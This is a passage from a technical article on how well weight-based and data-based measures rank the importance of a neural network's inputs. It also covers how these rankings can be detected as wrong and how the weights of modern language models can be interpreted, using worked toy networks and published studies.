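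In the two-input network used to introduce the measures, unit 2 has input-hidden weights of 1 and 3 and a hidden-output weight of 0.5. Dividing its incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 10 changes these weights to 0.1, 0.3 and 5. The table shows the scores before and after this change, assuming the units are ReLUs.

| Measure | Before (x_1, x_2) | After (x_1, x_2) |
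|---|---|---|
| Garson | 45.8%, 54.2% | 45.8%, 54.2% |
| Output-weighted Garson | 60.7%, 39.3% | 40.6%, 59.4% |
| Olden | 6.5, 4.5 | 6.5, 4.5 |

The output-weighted Garson measure now ranks x_2 first, although the two networks compute the same function. The new scores are 3 × 2/3 + 5 × 1/4 = 3.25 for x_1 and 3 × 1/3 + 5 × 3/4 = 4.75 for x_2. Rescaling by other factors can give x_1 any share of the total score between 25% and 66.7%, because x_1 has a quarter of the weight entering unit 2 and two thirds of the weight entering unit 1.

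Olden's scores stay the same because each path contains one incoming and one outgoing weight, so the factors cancel. Garson's original measure stays the same only because it does not use the hidden-output weights.

Training settles on one of these equivalent sets of weights for reasons that have little to do with the importance of the inputs. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that rescaling a unit changes how fast training adjusts its incoming weights relative to its outgoing ones. The scale at the start of training can therefore influence the scale at the end. Many training procedures also penalise the sum of the squared weights. For a given function, this penalty is lowest when each unit's outgoing weight is equal in size to the square root of the sum of its squared incoming weights. Rescaling the two-input network in this way gives output-weighted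 Garson scores of 53.0% and 47.0%, a third pair of scores for the same function.

A similar problem affects methods that rank hidden units to remove the least important ones. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that rescaling can arbitrarily change a ranking based on the variance of each unit's output. Multiplying this variance by the sum of the unit's squared outgoing weights gives a score that rescaling does not affect.

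The output-weighted Garson measure could be repaired in a similar way, by summing the absolute products along each input's paths without first converting the incoming weights to shares. In the two-input network, this gives 6.5 for x_1 and 4.5 for x_2, or 59.1% and 40.9%, both before and after rescaling. Pizarroso and colleagues describe Garson's measure this way, adding another formula to those already used under his name. The repaired version would still give x_1 91% in the network with two opposite copies of a unit.

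*Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) describes a second symmetry, swapping two hidden units in the same layer along with all their weights. The swap does not affect the importance measures, because they sum over the hidden units. Rescaling is also less of a problem for sigmoid and tanh units, because multiplying their total input by ten does not multiply their output by ten.

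### The scale of the inputs

Researchers can rescale the inputs in several ways before training, and their choice affects the scores. Suppose the outcome is simply x_1 + x_2. x_1 has a standard deviation of 3 and a range of 10, and x_2 has a standard deviation of 2 and a range of 20 because of a few extreme values. A linear network that reproduces this outcome from the rescaled inputs has to make up for the rescaling with its weights:

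| Inputs divided by | Score of x_1 | Score of x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 2 |
| Range | 10 | 20 |

All three networks make the same predictions, and Olden's scores are exact for each. But the scores measure the effect of changing an input by one original unit in one network, one standard deviation in another and the full range in the third. So the claim that x_2 is twice as important as x_1 is incomplete unless it specifies the size of the change.

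Niño-Adan, Portillo and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Influence on ANN-Based Models Performance*, argue that measures based on the weights should take this rescaling into account. They divide each input's overall weight by the factor used to rescale that input. With the weights in the table, this would return both scores to 1 in every row. The correction is useful for someone who wants to know the effect of one original unit, but it makes the scores depend on those units again. If x_1 were a length in metres, recording it in feet would change its corrected score.

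To limit this, Niño-Adan and colleagues first divide each input by the smallest power of ten that brings all its values below 1. This usually removes the difference between metres and kilometres, but it creates sudden jumps. They divide an input with a maximum of 99 by 100 and one with a maximum of 101 by 1,000, so a single additional case could change an input's corrected score about tenfold. They also derived and tested their correction with networks that had no nonlinear activation function. In other networks, the corrected scores would still contain all the errors from ignoring the slopes.

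Slopes depend on the scale of the inputs too, and Pizarroso and colleagues recommend normalising the inputs before comparing them.

### Can signs reveal interactions?

Two inputs interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. A ranking of single inputs cannot show this, but some researchers have also tried to read interactions from the weights. Kingston and colleagues give the rule that inputs interact if their weights into the same hidden unit have opposite signs. They did not test this rule, since their simulated process was linear and contained no interactions.

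Four ReLU units are enough to test it. The inputs in the table are either 0 or 1.

| Unit | Signs | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | Do the inputs interact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ(x_1 + x_2 − 1) | Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| φ(x_1 + x_2) | Equal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| φ(x_1 − x_2) | Opposite | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| φ(x_1 − x_2 + 1) | Opposite | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | No |

The first unit computes logical AND, so raising x_1 from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the result when x_2 is 1 and has no effect when x_2 is 0. The inputs therefore interact, even though their weights have the same sign. In the fourth unit the weights have opposite signs, but the inputs do not interact, because raising x_1 adds 1 whatever the value of x_2.

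The rule therefore fails in both directions. The first two units differ only in their bias, as do the last two, so no rule that uses only the weights could classify all four correctly.

The signs of the weights give some information about the direction of an interaction. If a ReLU unit has a positive outgoing weight and two inputs have weights of the same sign, raising one input never lowers the effect of the other, as in the AND unit. Effects are signed here, so a negative effect is lower than zero. If the weights have opposite signs, raising one input never raises the effect of the other. In the third unit, the effect of x_1 falls from 1 to 0 when x_2 rises from 0 to 1, and the effect of x_2 falls from 0 to −1 when x_1 rises from 0 to 1. This rule does not hold for sigmoid or tanh units, because their slopes rise and then fall as the total input increases.

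### Looking for shared hidden units

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) introduced a more careful method called Neural Interaction Detection (NID). It uses the fact that a network's output just adds up the results of the last hidden layer. Two inputs x_1 and x_2 can therefore interact only if some hidden unit receives information from both, directly or through earlier units. Otherwise, their effects are only added together.

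In most trained networks, however, nearly every input has at least a small weight to every hidden unit, so this condition excludes almost nothing. Tsang and colleagues therefore estimate how strongly each pair could interact. For inputs i and k in a network with one hidden layer, the score is

S_ik = Σ_j |v_j| min(|w_ij|, |w_kj|)

The score uses the smaller of the two incoming weights because an interaction needs both inputs, so a large weight for one cannot make up for a weight of zero for the other. In simulations, the minimum found more correct interactions than five other ways of combining the weights, including the average and the maximum. In deeper networks, the score replaces |v_j| with the sum of the absolute weight products along all paths from the unit to the output. This sum is an upper limit on how sensitive the output can be to the unit, at least for activation functions such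 as ReLU whose slope never exceeds 1.

For the network that computes the distance between x_1 and x_2, the method gives the pair x_1 and x_2 a score of 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 and the other two pairs a score of 0, so it detects the relationship that Olden's measure missed. In the two-input network, the score is 3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5, and rescaling one of the units does not change it.

The method can also look for interactions among three or more inputs. For each unit in the first hidden layer, it considers the two inputs with the largest weights, then the three largest, and so on, which avoids checking every combination. Tsang and colleagues decide how many candidates to keep by adding them one by one to a simpler model until its predictions stop improving.

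In tests on ten artificial functions with known interactions, NID, applied to networks with four hidden layers, reached an average area under the curve (AUC) of 0.92. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen interacting pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-interacting pair, so guessing would give 0.5. Additive Groves, a much slower method based on decision trees, averaged 0.87, and three other methods averaged 0.70 to 0.76. On California house-price data, NID ranked the interaction between longitude and latitude first, which makes sense because together they specify a location.

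### The limits of Neural Interaction Detection

NID does not use the biases, so it gives all four units in the table of signs a score of 1, although only two of them contain an interaction. The score of 3.5 for the two-input network can also mislead. If the biases are zero and the inputs are never negative, both units are always active and the network computes 6.5 x_1 + 4.5 x_2, which contains no interaction.

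Later units can also undo an interaction. Tsang and colleagues give the example of φ(z) − φ(−z), where z is a weighted sum of two inputs. Both units combine the inputs nonlinearly, but their difference is always z. They consider exact cancellation highly unlikely in practice because of random variation in the weights.

Their own results suggest that approximate versions are more common. A standard network often modelled the separate effects of single inputs through shared units, which produced false interactions. When they added a small separate network for each input to take over these effects, the AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.996 for one function but fell from 0.98 to 0.70 for another. The second function contained the term √(x_8² + x_9² + x_10²), which the separate networks could approximate with one curve for each input. The low scores for these inputs may therefore have been faithful to the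 network, which had learned a version of the function with little interaction.

Tsang and colleagues also report that NID often identifies overlapping pairwise interactions, as in x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3, as a single interaction among all three inputs. They say that NID, like any such method, can miss interactions or detect false ones if the inputs are correlated.

*Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (2022) lists some practical difficulties. The scores have no fixed upper limit, so they are hard to compare between networks. They do not show whether an interaction is statistically significant or what form it takes. The method also assumes that interactions arise in the first hidden layer, although a network can first combine two inputs in a later layer.

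An alternative is to examine how the gradient itself changes. For two inputs, differentiating the gradient formula again gives

d²y/(dx_1 dx_2) = Σ_j v_j φ''(z_j) w_1j w_2j

where φ'' is the rate at which the slope of the activation function changes. This takes the biases and the data into account through z_j. However, as Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, point out, a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the edges between them. The formula would find no interaction even in the AND unit.

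Integrated Hessians solves this problem by replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation after training and adding up the changes along a straight line from a baseline to the case in question. It extends Integrated Gradients, an earlier method for single inputs, which multiplies the change in each input by the output's average slope with respect to that input along the line. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the AND unit is off for the first half and on for the second. The average slope is 1/2 for both inputs, so each receives half of the output of 1.

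Even Integrated Gradients can hide an interaction. If x_1 and x_2 are each 0 or 1, the distance between them is their XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The distance is zero everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so Integrated Gradients gives neither input any credit. Integrated Hessians shows that each input alone would raise the output, but a negative interaction cancels the two effects.

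In simulations with ten inputs and 20 interacting pairs, Janizek and colleagues found that their method identified the strongest interactions sooner than NID did. Their method also works with any network architecture, whereas NID is limited to feedforward networks. But their method requires a baseline and a separate calculation for each case, and each result describes only that case.

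## How have the measures done in tests where the right answer was known?

Small networks built by hand show that a ranking can be wrong, but not how often this happens after ordinary training. To measure that, researchers need data for which they know how much each input matters.

In an early comparison in 2003, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek applied several methods to networks trained on ecological field data. Nobody knew the true importance of the inputs, so the comparison could not establish which method was right. De Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, report that Gevrey and colleagues judged a method based on the network's slopes the best and classical stepwise selection, which adds or removes inputs one at a time, the worst. Garson's measure ranked the inputs reasonably well but gave unstable results.

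Olden and colleagues raised this objection in 2004 and repeated the comparison with simulated data, in which they had defined the relationships themselves. The rankings from Olden's measure had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true rankings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The other methods averaged between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's measure did worst. Only Olden's measure consistently ranked all the inputs correctly, while the others identified the first few important inputs at best.

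Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, found instead that Garson's measure was preferable to Olden's in every sample he simulated. He argued that most earlier comparisons shared methodological shortcomings, and he designed his simulation study to avoid them.

### Testing both measures on four equations

The shape of the simulated relationships is probably one reason for the disagreement. Olden's measure is exact for a linear network, so it has an advantage when the true relationships are close to linear. Only one of Fischer's four equations was linear.

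Da Costa reused these equations in her doctoral thesis, *Uso e estabilidade de seletores de variáveis baseados nos pesos de conexão* (2021). She drew 500 values for each of three independent inputs, a, b and c, from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1. For each equation, she trained 500 networks with 3 to 12 hidden units to predict the outcome, and another 500 to predict only whether the outcome was above or below its median. The table shows the number of networks, out of 500, in which the input was in its expected place.

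| Equation | Expected place | Garson, outcome | Olden, outcome | Garson, above or below | Olden, above or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + 0.5b + 0.1c | a first | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| a² + 0.5b + 0.1c | a first | 495 | 187 | 500 | 373 |
| −a² + 0.5b + 0.1c | a first (Garson) or last (Olden) | 500 | 494 | 500 | 491 |
| ab + 0.1c | c last | 498 | 491 | 500 | 378 |

The two measures did equally well on the linear equation. On the second equation, Garson's measure almost always ranked *a* first, but Olden's often did not, even though *a* accounts for about 96% of the outcome's variance. One likely cause is that a network can build the curve *a*² from some units that respond to high values of *a* and others that respond to low ones. The products of the weights along these two sets of paths have opposite signs and partly cancel. Only about 16% of the values of *a* were negative, but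 Olden's measure counts the units for that side of the curve in full.

The networks that predicted the outcome itself are a weak test, however. For the linear equation, Da Costa reports an average error of 0.158 of the outcome's range and considers this satisfactory. But 500 values from a normal distribution typically span about six standard deviations, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 0.165. A measure can hardly recover an equation that the network has not learned. The networks that predicted only "above or below" were right in 98% to 99.8% of cases, and with these networks too, Garson's measure did better on the second and fourth equations.

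This supports Fischer's preference for Garson's measure when relationships are nonlinear, but it does not explain why he also preferred it on linear data, where da Costa found no difference in the position of the most important input.

### What counts as the true importance

Da Costa treated the correlation between each input and the outcome as that input's true importance. She ignored the correlation's sign when testing Garson's measure, which is unsigned, but kept it when testing Olden's, so inputs with strong negative correlations belonged at the bottom of the correct ranking.

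This made the third equation an easy test for Olden's measure, because any negative score for a, however close to zero, put it last as long as b and c had positive scores. For the second equation, a had to score higher than b. Someone looking for the most important input would want a ranked first for both equations, and by that standard the ranking b, c, a would be wrong in nearly every network. Researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same scores, depending on whether they rank them with or without their signs.

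Correlation is also a poor standard for curved relationships. If a had a mean of 0 instead of 1, its correlation with a² would be zero, because high and low values of a would raise the outcome equally. It would then come last in the "true" ranking while still accounting for 88% of the outcome's variance in the second equation, so a measure that correctly ranked it first would fail the test.

Da Costa generated her inputs independently, so on the linear equation they rank in the same order by coefficient, correlation with the outcome or share of the variance. When inputs are correlated, the three rankings can differ, as they did in Vowels's simulation.

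### Measures that run data through the network

Several rival measures use the data as well as the trained network. The partial derivatives method, like NeuralSens, summarises the network's slopes across all cases. Kärkkäinen (2015), for example, averages the slopes' absolute values over the training data.

Lek's profile method moves one input from its minimum to its maximum in ten equal steps. It does this five times, holding all the other inputs at their minimum, then at their first quartile, median, third quartile and maximum. The median of the five outputs at each step forms a curve, and the input's importance is the difference between the curve's highest and lowest points. The related perturb method adds noise to one input, for instance 10% to 50% of its value, and measures how much the output changes.

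Permutation replaces an input's value in each case with its value from another, randomly chosen case, and measures how much the predictions get worse. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance in artificial neural networks*, tested a method of this kind on simulated data. It ranked the inputs at least as well as Olden's measure on every data set.

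An input's Shapley value is its share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. The calculation starts with all inputs unknown and reveals them one at a time. An input's share is the change in the expected output when its value is revealed, averaged over all possible orders.

The network that computes the distance between x_1 and x_2 and adds a tenth of x_3 shows how these measures differ. As before, the inputs are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

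| Measure | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute slope | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Profile | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Permutation (mean squared error) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0017 |
| Shapley values for the case (0.8, 0.3, 1) | 0.108 | 0.058 | 0.05 |

All four put x_3 last, whereas Olden's measure put it first. But they differ in how much importance they give it. The profile method gives x_3 a sixth of the total, although x_3 accounts for only 1.5% of the variance. The output mostly rises with x_1 when x_2 is low and mostly falls when x_2 is high. The profile method takes the median of these curves, which flattens them and makes x_1 look less important.

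The difference between this case's output of 0.6 and the average output of 0.383 is 0.217, and the three Shapley values add up to it, apart from rounding. Revealing x_1 first raises the expected output by 0.007, because its value here, 0.8, is about as far from a typical x_2 as x_1 usually is. Revealing it after x_2 raises the expected output by 0.21. Half of the possible orders put x_1 before x_2, so its Shapley value is the average of the two increases, 0.108. To rank the inputs for the whole network, one would have to average the absolute Shapley values over many cases.

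These measures depend only on the data and the function the network computes. They therefore account for biases, activation functions and units that are never active, and rescaling a hidden unit without changing the function cannot change their scores. This avoids the main errors of Garson's and Olden's measures.

### Correlated inputs remain a problem

In the beach example, temperature and ice cream sales are always equal. Permutation would pair hot days with low sales, a combination that never occurred in the training data. The profile method also creates such combinations when it moves one input and holds the other fixed. A network's output for them depends on how much it happened to learn to rely on each input.

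A network that uses only sales would get a high permutation score for sales and zero for temperature. A network that uses half of each would get equal scores for the two. Both sets of scores would be faithful to their networks. The partial derivatives method uses only cases that occurred, but it still measures what would happen if one input changed without the other. Shapley values require a choice between the interventional and observational versions, which can disagree when inputs are correlated.

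Therefore, when inputs are correlated, even a perfect measure of functional importance can give different rankings each time a network is retrained. A change in the ranking may come from an error in the measure or from a real difference between the networks.

### Training the same network fifty times

De Oña and Garrido measured how much rankings vary in practice. They used 858 survey responses from bus passengers in Granada, who had rated the overall quality of the service and 12 aspects of it, such as speed and cleanliness. They trained 50 networks at each size from 1 to 30 hidden units and chose six hidden units, which gave the lowest average error. The 50 networks with six hidden units differed only in their random starting weights.

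The scores varied widely from network to network, even though most of the trained networks predicted accurately, with an average error below 5%. With Olden's measure and partial derivatives, the relative importance of any aspect of the service could be anywhere between 0% and 100%. The profile and perturb methods were somewhat steadier. The profile method, for example, always scored the frequency of buses above 70% and cleanliness below 50%.

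De Oña and Garrido's solution was to average over all 50 networks. The table shows the results for six of the 12 aspects, as percentages of the highest score.

| Aspect | Profile | Perturb | Olden | Partial derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Speed | 77.7 | 63.6 | 76.0 | 72.9 |
| Information | 64.2 | 42.9 | 66.7 | 71.0 |
| Punctuality | 54.5 | 32.9 | 51.4 | 64.1 |
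| Safety | 53.3 | 32.9 | 51.4 | 48.1 |
| Cleanliness | 3.4 | 7.1 | 27.4 | 44.0 |

After averaging, all four methods ranked the same three aspects as most important, but their importance percentages still differed. De Oña and Garrido recommend asking an expert which method's percentages are most plausible. This would favour scores that match what the expert already believes, which makes an explanation more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

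The very low profile score for cleanliness may come from the averaging. De Oña and Garrido averaged the 50 curves before taking the difference between the highest and lowest points. If the predicted quality rises with cleanliness in some networks and falls in others, the average curve can be flat even if cleanliness matters in every network.

Averaging reduces random variation, but it cannot correct an error that all the networks share. In the network that computes the distance between two inputs, Olden's measure would give x_1 a score of zero however many copies one averaged. The average also describes the group of networks, and may not accurately describe the one a researcher uses for predictions.

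Da Costa proposed a voting method instead. Each network ranks the inputs, and an input's confidence is the share of networks that put it in its most common position. If three of five networks put an input first and two put it second, its confidence is 0.6. On the simulated data, the average confidence was 0.94 for Garson's measure and 0.82 for Olden's, and the number of hidden units made no significant difference.

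*Evaluation of feature selection methods based on artificial neural network weights* (Luíza da Costa, Dias de Lima and Barbosa, 2021), an article based on these experiments, reports that both measures were considerably less stable on real data. Correlations among the inputs may be one reason, because a network can more easily use one input in place of another when the two are correlated, and the simulated inputs were independent.

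High confidence does not guarantee a correct ranking. A measure that made the same mistake in every network would have a confidence of 1.

Da Costa also tried to make the measures more stable by combining them with ReliefF, which scores inputs from the data without using a neural network. She found the combinations more effective than the original measures. But part of each combined score doesn't depend on the network, so the scores could become more stable while describing the network less faithfully.

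### How widely researchers use the measures

Few researchers take these precautions. Da Costa reviewed 311 articles from 2015 to October 2020 that used weight-based measures. The number rose from 27 in 2015 to 72 in the first ten months of 2020. The articles came from 54 subject areas, most often engineering, and their networks typically had about nine inputs. Garson's measure was used in 241 articles, more than twice as many as used Olden's, even though Olden and colleagues had rated Garson's the worst more than a decade earlier.

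In 252 of the articles (81%), the researchers calculated the scores from a single network and reported no results for others. In another 38, they trained several networks and used only the most accurate one. They averaged the scores over several networks in just 21 articles, using between four and 10,000 networks.

One team in the review, Schmitt and colleagues, trained ten networks of the same design to predict membrane clogging in a wastewater plant. Some of the networks predicted about equally well, but Garson's measure ranked the inputs in a different order for each network. The team continued its study without the rankings. Da Costa found no other article in her review that compared input rankings across networks.

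Garson's measure is still in use. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality*, published in April 2026, applied it to 10,885 questionnaires from Wuhan, China. The network had 54 indicators in eight groups, and the measure assigned the most importance to "Healthy & Comfortable" (25.6%) and "Safety Toughness" (17.7%). The article recommends that policymakers prioritize public services, safety infrastructure and affordable housing.

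Such advice assumes that improving these things would make residents happier. Even a perfect score for the network would not show this, and answers to 54 questions about the same city are probably correlated.

### Removing one part of a network at a time

Measures that use data also leave out the intermediate steps. Suppose x_1 is the number of adults in the water and x_2 the number of children. One network adds them in a single ReLU unit and doubles the result. Another passes each number through its own ReLU unit, doubles both and adds the results. Both networks compute 2x_1 + 2x_2, so slopes, profiles, permutation and Shapley values are the same for both, even though only the first network calculates the total number of people in the water.

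An obvious way to study the inside of a network is to remove a unit or connection and see what changes. A group of neuroscientists tested this method, which they call lesioning, on a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that played the arcade game Space Invaders. They produced the network with an algorithm that gradually changes both connections and weights. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play.

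They first removed every neuron and every connection, one at a time. The results seemed contradictory, because removing neuron 0's connection to itself did the most damage of any single removal, but removing neuron 0 along with all 11 of its connections had almost no effect.

Neuron 0 stood for the action "do nothing". One input strongly activated it, and its connection to itself suppressed it. Without this self-connection, neuron 0 became so active that the network eventually stopped playing. Removing the neuron, or just its connection from that input, prevented this. The table simplifies the game by scoring normal play as 1 and doing nothing as 0.

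| Connection from the input | Self-connection | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 1 |
| Present | Removed | 0 |
| Removed | Present | 1 |
| Removed | Removed | 1 |

Removing one connection at a time from the intact network makes the self-connection seem essential and the connection from the input seem irrelevant. It doesn't show that the self-connection matters because it cancels the harm done by the connection from the input.

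Shapley values can also measure the importance of a network's parts, by averaging the effect of adding each part over all the orders in which the parts could be added. Adding the self-connection first changes nothing, and adding it second raises the result from 0 to 1, so its value is 1/2. Adding the connection from the input first lowers the result from 1 to 0, and adding it second changes nothing, so its value is −1/2. The signs were the same in the real network, where the self-connection had the highest value of any connection and the connection from the input had a large negative value.

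A second single-removal test would not have revealed the problem. The researchers also measured how much each removal changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. The removals that lowered the score most also tended to change the correlations most, which seemed to confirm the first ranking. The Shapley values showed no such association.

The two methods measure different things, however. Removing neuron 0 correctly shows whether the intact network can do without it. The Shapley value, which was highest for neuron 0, describes its average contribution across many damaged versions of the network. Removing parts one at a time is misleading when people take a small effect to mean that a part does nothing.

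Shapley values also take a lot of computation. The 51 connections can be present or removed in more than two quadrillion combinations, so the researchers estimated the values from 1,000 random orders. The values only identified which connections to investigate. To find out what these connections did, the researchers had to follow the neurons' activity during the game. They saw that, without the self-connection, neuron 0 took about 150 time steps to overtake the neuron for "move right and fire".

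## Can the weights of large modern networks be read at all?

Nearly all language models are transformers. They predict the next piece of a text, called a token. For every token, a transformer keeps a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its result to it. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. The layers between them, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), are ordinary hidden layers that process each token separately.

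One can still multiply weights along paths in such a network, as Olden's measure does. But even a tiny language model with four MLPs of 3,072 hidden units each has 3,073⁴, or about 89 trillion, paths without counting attention, because each path either goes through one of an MLP's hidden units or skips the MLP.

The layer-by-layer calculation remains quick, but inactive ReLU units block a larger share of the paths in deeper networks. If each unit were active in half the cases, independently of the others, a path through four units would be fully active in one case in 16. In attention layers, the strength of the connection between two tokens depends on the text, so there is no fixed weight to multiply.

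### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". The easiest network to read would have one hidden unit for each feature. A network that represents more features than it has hidden units can instead give each feature a direction, meaning a particular combination of values across the hidden units, and let the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Each hidden unit and each weight then helps represent many features.

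Three features in two hidden dimensions are enough to show the effect. Feature 1 has the direction (1, 0), feature 2 has (−0.5, 0.87) and feature 3 has (−0.5, −0.87), which are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The network stores its inputs by multiplying each direction by the strength of its feature and adding the results. It reads each feature out with the same two weights that stored it, followed by a ReLU.

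The products of the weights along the two paths from x_1 to the second output add up to 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. The total is −0.5 from any feature to another feature's output and 1 from a feature to its own output.

| Features active at strength 1 | Hidden values | Totals before ReLU | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
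| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

According to the path products, x_1 should affect the second output half as strongly as x_2 does, in the opposite direction. But when only feature 1 is active, the ReLU changes the second output from −0.5 to 0, and the whole output is correct. When features 1 and 2 are both active, each has an output of 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement works well if features are rarely active. If each is active in 1% of cases, independently of the others, an active feature is alone 98% of the time.

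*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), a research note from the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "interference weights" for connections like the one with weight −0.5. They arise because the features have to share dimensions, and they make the network's errors worse or at least do not reduce them. One cannot tell this from the weights alone, because the same network would have been exactly right if the task had been to report each feature minus half the sum of the other two. The −0.5 would then have been a real part of the solution.

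An explanation that left out the interference weights would not be entirely faithful, because they cause two active features to read 0.5. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Still, they would like to filter these weights out for many purposes.

### Telling interference from real weights

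Olah and colleagues trained two larger networks of the same kind, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starts. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

In a harder example, Olah and colleagues put 128 features into 16 dimensions and had the network compute combinations of them. The real weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring the small weights would no longer separate the two. A more reliable test is to remove one weight at a time and see whether the network's errors increase. But the number of weights between features grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features would require 100 trillion tests. They call their results very preliminary.

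A year later, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a substitute trained to reproduce the MLP's results using features that are easier to interpret. They then multiplied out the weight matrices to get about 331 million direct weights, one for each pair of tokens, features or outputs that could affect each other.

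The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output favours the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the largest weights can mislead about what the model has learned. Sorting the weights by their average effect on the model's predictions instead put plausible capitalised endings at the top for "IN", including the "E" that completes ACETYLCHOLINE. For some other features, such as one for Chinese text, the largest weights made sense without this sorting.

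Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the model's loss by only 0.01. The loss is the average penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability, and it was about 3.3 at the end of training. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 but still left about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that they need a better set of features, not a better way of sorting the weights. Their sorting also required running the model on more than 500 million tokens, so it doesn't use the weights alone.

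Ordinary hidden units may be less tangled than this suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP units form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's internal values as a long list of mostly zeros. However, the paper's method uses gradients, not the weights alone, to trace how the units work together.

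### Training with most weights set to zero

Another option is to train a network in a way that discourages superposition. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They kept all the weights at first and then gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Because each hidden unit has so few connections, it is hard for a model to spread a feature over many units.

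They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of internal parts that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same loss on Python code. Disabling only the circuit severely impaired performance on the task, so the rest of the network could not easily replace it.

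The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One hidden unit is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first unit to locate the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The circuit's main parts have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that Gao and colleagues think someone might understand them without knowing the task in advance.

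A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, the same as one in 20, so the model should miss the second closing bracket when a nested list is long. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the complete model, and found that dense models of similar ability fail in the same way. This is better evidence for their explanation than the small size of the circuit, because the explanation predicted errors on inputs that they had not used to find it. But the circuit's parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

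*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* also reports that freezing the parts outside a circuit at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and that many parts still serve several purposes in more complex tasks. Turner and colleagues report that Drori repeated the training and found small, interpretable circuits that could be unfaithful to the model's computation.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether each weight can have its own explanation. A large share of the weights can in weight-sparse models, but not in dense models. Most weights in a sparse model are zero and trivial to explain, but a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights also passed the tests.

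The main drawback is the extra computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce models that compete with the best dense ones. The 2026 tests of individual weights still used one of their coding models and small models trained on simple stories. For comparison, the 2020 language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters.

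A weight-sparse model is also a different network from the one people use. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values at each layer. They changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark after a string that had opened with a double one. The effect was weaker on a second task, and they describe the results as preliminary.

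### Splitting trained weights into components

Parameter decomposition splits the weights of a trained network into parts that add up to the original weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) represents each weight matrix as a sum of matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input and produces output along one direction.

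In the network with three features, the first weight matrix has one column for each feature:

| | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimension 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hidden dimension 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

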